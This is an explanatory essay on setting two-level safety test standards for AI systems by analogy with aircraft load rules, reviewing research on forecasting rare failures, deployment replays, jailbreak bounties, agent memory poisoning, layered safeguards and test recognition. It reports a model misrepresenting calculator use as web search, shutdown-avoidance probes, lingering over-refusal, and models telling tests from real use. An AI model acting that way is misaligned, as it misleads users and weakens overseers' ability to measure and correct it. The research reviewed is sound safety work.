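Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

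1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63 percent, although each query almost always fails.

To forecast the worst query, the researchers first convert each probability into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, shows that the maxima of many different distributions settle into one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

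log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the slope a, which is negative, and the constant b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one where S equals 1/n, which gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

They use Q(n) as the forecast for the worst of n queries, and convert it back to a probability with exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the probability's exponent by the same factor. Suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460. For 100,000 queries it is about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 queries would learn that a deployment of 100,000 may well include a query that elicits the failure about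 once in 60 tries.

An elicitation probability depends on both the model and the query, so it is more like the stress inside an aircraft part than the load on the wing. A regulator could not use it to set the same test level for every model. But a developer can use it to estimate how close the worst query in a deployment of a given size is likely to come to causing a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

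For the main experiment, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had tuned to help with any request to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They removed queries that gave away the answer, then calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with a particular harmful sentence.

The straight-line method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, predicted the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from test sets of 100 to 1,000 others. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. The straight-line method's average error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

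The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. For a standard, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would make both test levels too low.

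The straight line did better on the other two quantities. For behaviour frequency, its average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. For aggregate risk, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten for the straight line and 2.5 for the bell curve.

The probability of one exact sentence is quick to calculate, but a model can reveal the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. They correctly forecast 75 percent of the time whether the worst query would produce a key term in more than half of its answers.

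They also tested ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no instructions in the test set made the bad choice the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

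All these results assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not change their methods in response to the model. The deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can be consistently too low on messages from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

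The method works only if the line stays straight up to the size of the deployment and the test set includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be worst. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million is of a kind that makes a model comply. A test of a million prompts would probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, a single model wrote all the queries from similar instructions, so their test sets were probably less likely to miss a whole kind of query.

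Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can differ by any amount at their extremes, however small the KL divergence and Wasserstein distance between them. So a tester who measures a small distribution shift can't conclude that the worst inputs are about as bad as before. In one experiment, models had to keep a password secret. When the test set contained only the mildest family of prompts, the average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

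They address this by training the model until the forecast fits it. In the two main experiments, this reduced the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 and about 60. But the training needs samples of the inputs expected in deployment. A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

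Another obstacle is the amount of computation needed to sample thousands of answers to each query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model than from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. Testers can use this method only if they have access to the model's internals.

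Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each request, 74 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent after another model paraphrased the request without trying to break the safeguards. An estimate of the worst pressure therefore has to cover the ways people might phrase a request as well as its subject.

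Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case on new queries fairly reliably. However, they randomly assigned 30 percent of 7,725 paraphrases to the test set and the rest to the deployment set, so both sets probably contained versions of the same requests. The deployment set was also little more than twice the size of the test set.

A developer can avoid extrapolation by choosing a distribution of prompts and searching it directly for the most extreme behaviour. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this in stages. They keep the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generate similar ones, and repeat. If they kept the worst tenth at each of three stages, and half of the last group crossed the threshold, the estimated probability would be 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. They used this method to measure excessively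 long answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. The results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A regulator could use such a distribution to compare models, but would still need data on real use to set the lower test level.

### Evidence from real use

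Developers can learn a lot about how people will use a new model from how they used the last one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company cuts off a real conversation with the old model after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looks for misbehaviour in these replies to predict how the new model will behave after release. Once the model is released, the company runs the same grader on its real conversations to check the prediction.

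OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 84 percent of cases. OpenAI also has older tests built from prompts that caused trouble before, but these cover only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For that content, the replays were right in 92 percent of cases and the older tests in 54 percent. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

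The method greatly underestimated the rate of one behaviour. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages when the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which OpenAI can partly fix. Overall, the replays were also no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although they were more accurate for the behaviours whose rates changed most.

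Replays cover common situations much better than extreme ones, which is their main weakness for a two-level standard. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure a behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The data also leave out temporary chats, business accounts, programs that connect directly to the model, and people who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improvements, so they could easily miss a careful attacker. And because the user's messages are fixed, a replay cannot show how an attacker would change tactics against the new model. OpenAI treats the method as a complement to red teaming, and its December 2026 publication *How we measure alignment* covers deployment simulation alongside adversarial audits.

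Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of an agent's tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. Another model then judged which run in each pair was real and which was simulated. It chose the simulated run as the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs without this material and 49.5 percent with it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents with a simpler simulation that can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) explains that the bank replaces tools that could change anything with imitations, so the simulation doesn't test delays or lasting side effects.

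Outside researchers can make rougher estimates with public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator could therefore check a developer's estimates for common behaviours without seeing its customers' conversations.

Incident reports can reveal kinds of pressure that nobody thought to test. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and includes six reports from the previous six months. A few reports cannot show how often something happens, but even one can justify adding a new kind of pressure to the tests, as the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 did for rudder reversals.

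Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, give some idea of how much effort determined attackers will make. In early 2025, Anthropic reported on a bounty for a model protected by filters called Constitutional Classifiers. In over 3,000 hours of work, 183 people failed to find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then put an updated version online for a week. Of the 339 people who tried it, four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The systems and rules differed, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a regulator should not treat 3,000 hours without a success as proof that a system will withstand any likely attacker.

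In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users first and watches what they do. This provides real data on ordinary use and some on attacks. But the worst pressure grows with the number of users, so a year's trial in one shop from the refund example would give an estimate of about 300, when the level needed for a thousand shops is 600. Attackers may also wait until a system is widely used and worth more effort to attack.

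### Why the estimate does not stay valid

A general-purpose model has no natural boundary like the flight envelope. One chatbot may help with homework, write software and give medical advice on the same day, and its users will find uses the developer never listed. Williams and colleagues note that past conversations may not match future ones because of new applications, world events, outside tools and seasonal changes. The four releases they studied were successive versions of one product, and they warn against relying on the results after a sudden change in what a model can do. Misbehaviour rates varied considerably from week to week within a single release, although OpenAI was changing its instructions to the models at the same time.

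Attackers improve as AI improves, because they can use it to write their attacks. Jones and colleagues compared queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with queries by the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, Sonnet's worst query was more dangerous than Haiku's for the same number of queries, and the risk from Sonnet's queries also grew faster as their number rose. A stronger attacking model may therefore change both the forecast's starting point and its slope. If the effort available to attackers doubled every six months, it would exceed 1.5 times the original estimate after about three and a half months.

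Publishing the test levels could also help attackers. If a refund agent has passed a test with 300 attempts, a fraudster who knows this can plan for 1,000. The regulator could instead publish the method and give the exact number only to the developer. Developers would still know the requirement in advance, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the level was high enough.

### Capping the pressure

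A developer can limit what users are able to do instead of predicting everything they might do. Narrowing the permitted use makes the conditions easier to list. A refund agent that can read only the customer's own orders and pay at most 50 pounds has far fewer ways to fail than a general assistant with access to the shop's bank account. A medical model can reject images from scanners that its developer has not tested. To limit operational pressure, the developer can cap the number of steps and make the agent stop when no permitted option is left.

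The limits have to be technical, because a ban in the terms of use does not stop an attacker. Similarly, a manufacturer may design an aeroplane for lower load factors only if the aeroplane cannot exceed them in flight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxes (environments that restrict what a model can reach) and safeguards that block outputs among its protections.

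A rate limit caps the number of attempts from each account. If the shop allows 200 refund messages per account per year, the lower test level for one account is 200 by design, and publishing that number does little harm. But a fraudster with five accounts gets 1,000 attempts, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the shop checks who opens an account. The cap also doesn't limit the total number of attempts by all users, which matters when one success anywhere would be a disaster.

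A rate limit also can't stop an attacker from developing a jailbreak on another model and sending only the finished version, although in *Risk Under Pressure* the success rate of such attacks levelled off at about 15 percent. If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run it on their own computers as much as they like. For such models, the regulator has to estimate the pressure without relying on a rate limit.

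For a narrow service with verified accounts, a developer can make a defensible estimate and check it against actual use. It should repeat the estimate on a fixed schedule, and sooner if the system gets new tools or the recorded pressure passes the lower test level. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries as they arrive, which would show how close the model is to failing and how much longer it can run at low risk. For a general-purpose model open to everyone, the developer can estimate common misbehaviour quite well, but the figure for the worst attack will be partly a guess, so the regulator should state that figure as an assumption with an expiry date.

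## Lasting damage and outright failure in AI systems

After a static test, engineers can see whether a wing has sprung back, stayed bent or broken. An AI standard needs tests that distinguish as clearly between a brief error, lasting damage and outright failure.

When China Airlines Flight 006 landed with bent wings, investigators could measure the damage. An AI system can also do damage that leaves no trace in the system. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, the patient may die and the chatbot may be unchanged. A standard therefore has to cover both the state of the system after the test and the effects of its actions during the test.

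### Three versions of the lower requirement

At the lower test level, a regulator could forbid all unsafe output, require errors to stop when the pressure stops, or require that someone can undo their effects. These versions give different verdicts on four cases:

- A chatbot gives one wrong medical answer and then goes back to giving right ones.
- An attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory, and the note misleads the agent in later sessions.
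- A model reveals once how to make a dangerous substance, then refuses every later request.
- A classifier's accuracy on X-rays falls from 95 to 85 percent while a hospital uses a borrowed scanner, and recovers when the old scanner returns.

| Case | No unsafe output | Errors stop with the pressure | Effects can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical answer | Fails | Passes | Passes if someone corrects it before the patient acts |
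| Corrupted memory | May pass if the test covers only one session | Fails | Passes if staff can remove the note and reverse what the agent did because of it |
| Dangerous information | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Classifier | Fails | Passes | Passes if doctors re-read the images in time |

Almost any system with many users would violate a ban on all unsafe output, because even very rare errors become likely over enough queries. Even the aircraft rule allows slight lasting changes. The ban could also miss the corrupted memory, because the agent may do nothing wrong on the day the attacker plants the note.

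Requiring errors to stop when the pressure stops is the closest equivalent to requiring a wing to spring back. This test catches corrupted memory, but it would pass a model that revealed dangerous information and then refused the next request.

Requiring reversible effects deals with that case. For the other cases, the verdict depends on where people use the system. A hospital pharmacist may catch a wrong dose that a patient at home would take. This is a reason to certify a system for a particular use.

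A better lower requirement would combine the last two versions. The operator must be able to reverse the effects of any error within a stated time, and the system must return to its earlier behaviour. Testers could measure the return with the same set of tasks before and after:

lasting change = failure rate after recovery − failure rate before the pressure

The regulator would set a tolerance for this difference, which would serve the same purpose as the word "detrimental" in the aircraft rule. It would also have to define recovery. A wing recovers when the load is removed, but an AI system may need someone to correct it, restart it or delete part of its memory.

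### Recovery within a conversation

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) measured a difference much like this one. A simulated user insisted more and more strongly on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then told the model to ignore that pressure. Shnaidman took the probability of the wrong answer after this reset and subtracted its probability in a fresh conversation.

On questions about common misconceptions, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer a probability of 17 percent in a fresh conversation, 90 percent under pressure and 67 percent after the reset. The version with 7 billion parameters recovered almost completely, going from 10 percent to 93 percent and back to 11 percent. On a harder set of questions, the 7-billion-parameter version went from 8 to 97 percent under pressure and fell only to 34 percent after the reset.

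Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations. A model counted as recovered only if it came close to its original behaviour on five measures. For example, the probability of the wrong answer had to be within 2.5 percentage points of its original value. Telling the model to reset and having the user admit the mistake each worked in 2 of the 14 combinations. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting the history worked in all 14. Adding trusted evidence while keeping the history raised average accuracy from 37 to 93 percent, but Shnaidman had built that evidence from the correct answers.

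The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. But they show that the same system can pass or fail depending on the recovery step. If the developer is allowed to delete the history, the system will nearly always pass, but a customer in the middle of a long task may need to keep that history.

Longer conversations can also go wrong without hostile pressure. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that the performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39 percent when users revealed a task over several messages. Models that took a wrong turn did not recover. *Drift No More?* (2025) had more encouraging results. Models' departure from their original instructions levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. These findings are compatible because a model can stop getting worse without returning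 to where it started.

Excessive caution can also persist. In *Old Habits Die Hard* by Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), three open models refused 90 percent of the time after refusing the previous question, compared with 33 percent after answering it. The researchers placed similar questions next to each other, so some of this pattern would appear even if earlier responses had no effect on later ones. Still, testers should check whether an attack leaves a system refusing honest customers.

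### Damage that an agent inherits

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio for profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. All the models except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, kept to the goal for 30 rounds. The researchers then had the stronger models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it drifted from its goal. Several continued its mistake, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. The pressure continued after the takeover, so this experiment did not test whether models recover once the pressure stops.

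In another version, the agents had to switch partway through from reducing emissions to making a profit. When newer models replaced GPT-4o-mini after the longer of two first phases, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares they had inherited. Asking these agents only to state their goal would not have revealed the lasting damage.

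Long-term memory can carry damage into a new session. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that checks outside sources in the background. They placed false advice on a simulated social network where the agent would read it. The advice did not reach long-term memory unless the user asked the agent to save something. When asked to review the session and save useful findings, the agent saved the false advice in 91 percent of runs, and the advice influenced a later session in 76 percent. Giving the agent web search reduced the latter figure to 42 percent. When only one of 20 posts was false, the agent saved it in 29 percent of runs and followed it later in 18 percent. The experiments used an OpenClaw version from January 2026 and a single family of models.

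A correction does not always remove the damage. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave agents an old claim, had them retrieve it six times, and then added a verified correction. Some agents only read the claim, while others also wrote a new version of it into memory after each retrieval. After the correction, the agents that only read the claim answered about 98 percent of questions correctly, compared with 64 to 68 percent for those that wrote new versions.

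The old claim and its copies made up about 93 percent of what the second group retrieved before the correction, weighted by rank and similarity. The share fell to about 70 percent after the correction and was still about 65 percent after 30 more queries with no new writing. This is very close to permanent deformation, because the pressure had stopped and the agent had the right answer in its memory.

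Li and colleagues reduced the damage by limiting each original source to one record and excluding records that a verified correction had replaced. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, these steps and a final check of the answers raised accuracy from 82.5 to 92 percent. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the same method reduced accuracy from 38 to 21 percent. A repair that works in a test may therefore do harm in service if nobody there knows the right answer.

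An agent can also go wrong when its memories are intact but its records of which memories are still valid are corrupted. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, corrupted these records for six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. On one benchmark, the share of correct answers fell by 40.5 percentage points. In the full set of tests, which used a simpler scoring method, scores fell by 27.6 points, then rose by 27.5 when the researchers restored the correct records. The damage was reversible only because the researchers had a correct copy. An operator could keep dated backups for the same purpose.

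This kind of damage can occur without an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes agents that kept adding their own conclusions to memory. Depending on the first few steps, the memory ended up almost entirely true or almost entirely false, with up to 99 percent of it false. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) likewise found that errors in stored records spread to later tasks. Checking each entry before storing it can prevent much of this. In *ConsistencyGate* (2026), the memory of an agent that saved everything stayed 50 percent false, while such a check reduced the share to under 3 percent by the 90th turn.

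A lower-level test should therefore continue after the last attack, first with the recovery step the operator will actually use, then through several new sessions and ordinary tasks.

### Three versions of the upper requirement

At the upper level, the regulator could require that no catastrophe occurs, that the system shuts down safely, or that other safeguards contain the failure.

A rule against catastrophe directly addresses what people care about, but the regulator must first define catastrophe. Leaking instructions for a weapon would surely count. One wrong medical answer might kill one person, and the regulator would have to decide whether one death is enough. The regulator would also have to add up smaller errors. If the classifier's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent over 1,000 X-rays, it makes 100 extra wrong readings, none of which looks like a catastrophe on its own.

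Testers can observe a safe shutdown more easily. Shutting down suits the refund agent, and the classifier could stop when it detects an unfamiliar scanner. But a shutdown comes too late if a model has already revealed dangerous information, and restarting an agent does not clean its memory. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records can also cause harm. An attacker may want the shutdown, for example to close a competitor's shop.

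Containment allows the model to fail as long as something else prevents serious harm. A filter can block dangerous text, a payment limit can stop an agent with a corrupted memory from emptying an account, and a pharmacist can catch a wrong dose. This makes containment the most useful upper requirement for harms that cannot be undone. However, it relies on the remaining safeguards after one has already failed, a situation for which aircraft engineers have a separate rule.

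### The load a damaged aircraft must carry

The static tests at limit and ultimate load use a structure without cracks. In service, repeated loads far below limit load gradually crack metal, a process called fatigue. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air after fatigue cracks spread through their cabins. Designers came to rely on safe life, which means retiring a part before it is likely to crack, and fail-safe design, which means arranging for neighbouring parts to take over its load if it fails. According to Dayton Aerospace, an engineering consultancy, the old fail-safe rule required a structure with a failed part to carry 80 percent of limit load multiplied by 1.15, or 92 percent of limit load.

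In 1977, a Boeing 707-300 freighter flown by Dan-Air lost part of its tail to fatigue near Lusaka and crashed, killing all six people aboard. According to the training company Sofema (2023), Boeing had run a full fatigue test on the earlier 707-100 but not on this version, because the rules did not require one for a fail-safe design. The rule for fail-safe structures was also based on the assumption that any failure would be obvious in a general inspection, according to the FAA's *Discussion of the Differences Between Fail-Safe and Damage Tolerant Philosophies*. In 1978, the FAA added damage tolerance to Section 25.571, requiring inspections based on how cracks grow in each part.

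The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) requires manufacturers to show that a damaged structure can carry limit loads "considered as ultimate loads", so it must not break at limit load, but the factor of 1.5 no longer applies. The structure of the 80-tonne airliner in the earlier example must hold 300 tonnes when sound and 200 when cracked. The crack must also grow slowly enough for inspectors to find it. If they can first see it after 10,000 flights, and it would reduce strength to limit load after 22,000, inspecting every 6,000 flights gives them at least two chances to find it.

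AFGROW's *Residual Strength Guidelines*, from a handbook on damage-tolerant design, explains that the damaged structure must keep its limit-load strength so that the aircraft can continue in unrestricted use. A crew that does not know about a crack has no reason to fly more gently. If the damage is obvious, such as a hole made by engine fragments, the structure only has to carry the largest load expected during the rest of the flight.

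This approach can fail when many small cracks appear together. The FAA defines widespread fatigue damage as cracks at several places that together leave the structure too weak to meet the damage-tolerance rule (Flight Safety Foundation, 2011). It does not let manufacturers rely on inspections alone to prevent this, and requires a limit on the aeroplane's operational life. If damage tolerance is impractical for a part, as it may be for landing gear, the manufacturer may use safe life instead. An AI operator could similarly wipe an agent's memory on a schedule when nobody can inspect it reliably.

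### What is left when one safeguard fails

The equivalent question for AI is how much pressure the remaining safeguards can withstand after one has failed. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. Yang measured the safeguards separately and together. One was a set of 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in an action's text, and the others were four language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

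The rules missed 75 of the 560 actions. A judge running on Claude Opus missed 7 of those 75, or 9 percent, which was close to its 10.5 percent miss rate on all 560. A judge running on Claude Haiku missed 59 of the 560, and the Opus judge missed 29 of those, or 49 percent. The Opus judge was therefore a good backup for the rules but a poor one for the Haiku judge.

Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same protection:

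n = ln(share missed by all layers) / ln(typical share missed by one layer)

For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. The rules and the Opus judge together came to about 2 layers. The two judges' result resembles widespread fatigue damage, since safeguards that look sound separately can be weak in the same places. The cause is unclear, because some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise.

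Distribution shift weakened the rules alone much more than the rules combined with a judge. The rules missed 53 percent of the 87 actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud security, compared with about 6 percent of the other actions. Combined with any one judge, they missed only 1 to 3 of the 87 if referring an action to a person counts as stopping it, and 1 to 7 if it does not. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person, so its miss rate was 1.4 percent if referrals count as stops and 9.8 percent if they do not. A standard should count a referral as a success only if someone is there to deal with it.

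Improving one layer does not necessarily improve the whole system. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent when referrals counted as misses. But when the rules were combined with any three judges, the system caught nothing more with the new rules than with the old ones. A regulator should therefore require results for the whole system and for the system with each layer removed in turn.

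Such a test could follow the aircraft loads. The complete refund system would face the upper level of 300 attempts. Testers would then disable one safeguard at a time, and the rest would have to prevent any undeserved payment through the lower level of 200 attempts. The requirement could be lower if the operator can detect the failure at once and close the service or allow fewer attempts, as it is for obvious damage in flight. If a filter fails silently, the remaining safeguards need to withstand the full 200 attempts, and the operator needs regular checks to find the fault.

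None of the attackers in Yang's test adapted to the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then look for wording that also deceives the judge. A failed safeguard can also attract attackers, whereas a crack in a wing doesn't make gusts more likely.

### When a single failure is the catastrophe

A wing can bend permanently without breaking, but the harm from releasing dangerous information may have no such middle state. Once a model has revealed a working method for making a weapon, the recipient can copy it, and no later correction will help. Both requirements forbid that output, the lower because it can't be undone and the upper because it is catastrophic. If this objection is right, the two levels merge and only the stricter test at the upper level matters.

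Applying the requirement to the whole system can separate the levels again. At the lower level, the model itself must refuse. At the upper level, the model may write the dangerous text, but a filter must keep it from reaching the user. Testers can count the texts the filter catches as evidence of damage before a complete failure. An agent's actions can also have a state between refusal and complete failure if a separate system holds each large payment for an hour.

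How much protection this gives depends on whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose the model writes dangerous text once in 1,000 attempts, and the filter misses 1 percent of that text. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.3 percent. If the filter instead misses half of the dangerous text, as the Opus judge missed half of what got past the Haiku judge, the chance is about 14 percent.

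The reply does not work for every system. A developer who releases a model's weights cannot make users keep the filter, so the model's own refusal may be the only safeguard. The reply also fails for a live chat that shows each word before a filter has checked the answer. In those cases the objection holds, and a separate lower test adds no protection against irreversible harm.

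## Whether a pass under heavier pressure shows safety under lighter pressure

If a failure cannot be undone, a regulator has to rely mainly on the test under heavier pressure and treat a pass as evidence about safety under the lighter pressure of everyday use. For a wing, this evidence is strong, and it also applies to other wings of the same design.

Engineers can rely on a pass under a heavier load to show safety under a lighter one because more load of the same kind is harder to bear, the tested airframe matches the ones in service, and metal behaves the same in a test rig as in the air. AI systems don't reliably meet any of these conditions, though testers can partly compensate.

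### Different kinds of pressure

An AI system that resists one kind of pressure can still be weak against another. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model resisted these attacks better than any earlier Claude model on an outside benchmark, but gave undesirable answers to plainly harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

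Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has similar results. The model did at least as well as its predecessor on every prompt injection test, but as an agent it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The model also helped with legitimate security work most often, so it may just have been more willing to help with anything. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly easier to mislead with harmful system instructions. Similarly, extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to break with two classes of attack but easier with a third.

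Separate tests for each kind of pressure reduce this problem, but attackers can invent new methods, so the list of tests is never complete. Defences that passed fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. The testing team should therefore include people who can study the defence and adapt their attacks to it, within a stated budget of time and computing.

Even within one kind of pressure, heavier pressure isn't always harder to resist. An agent that refuses 300 attempts has also refused the first 200. But if testers rank attacks by how aggressive they look, the ranking may not match their actual difficulty. An agent might easily refuse a furious demand for 10,000 pounds and then believe a polite story about a lost parcel worth 20 pounds.

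A person's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to which tasks a model will do badly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared people and models on simple questions in 19 categories. Their scores had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did poorly at counting objects in pictures.

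### Passing once and passing every time

The full benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues had 18 models answer every question six times. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

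C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83 percent on single tries but only 33 percent on this measure. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries, but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be correct. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

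Simple arithmetic explains much of this drop. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 out of 16 only about 61 percent of the time. The best models did better than this because their errors tended to recur on the same questions. But success on one question was only weak evidence of success on its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four questions in a family right 80.5 percent of the time, compared with the 77.4 percent expected if its results on them were unrelated. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any error had errors on only one question, so a tester who tried only the other three would have found no errors.

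The researchers selected questions that at least one model got wrong, so these error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. People answered only 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly. The benchmark measures accuracy rather than resistance to attack, but occasional errors pose the same problem for a safety test.

Suppose the refund agent has an independent 1 in 500 chance of paying a fraudster on each attempt. It would have a 55 percent chance of passing the upper test of 300 attempts, but a later fraudster who made 200 attempts would have a 33 percent chance of getting paid. One pass at the upper level therefore doesn't show that the agent would pass the lower test. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such fraudsters would succeed, testers would need about 300 runs of 200 attempts each without a failure.

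A standard should therefore require repeated runs and varied wording, and count a case as passed only if the system passes every time. Developers can also make a model more consistent by having it reason for longer. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families with 16 correct answers from 63.1 to 80.5 percent, but the gain on questions about pictures was only 3.1 percentage points.

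### When a model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and agent sessions, and asked which were tests. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, where guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. These figures don't measure whether models look for signs of a test without being asked, or act on them.

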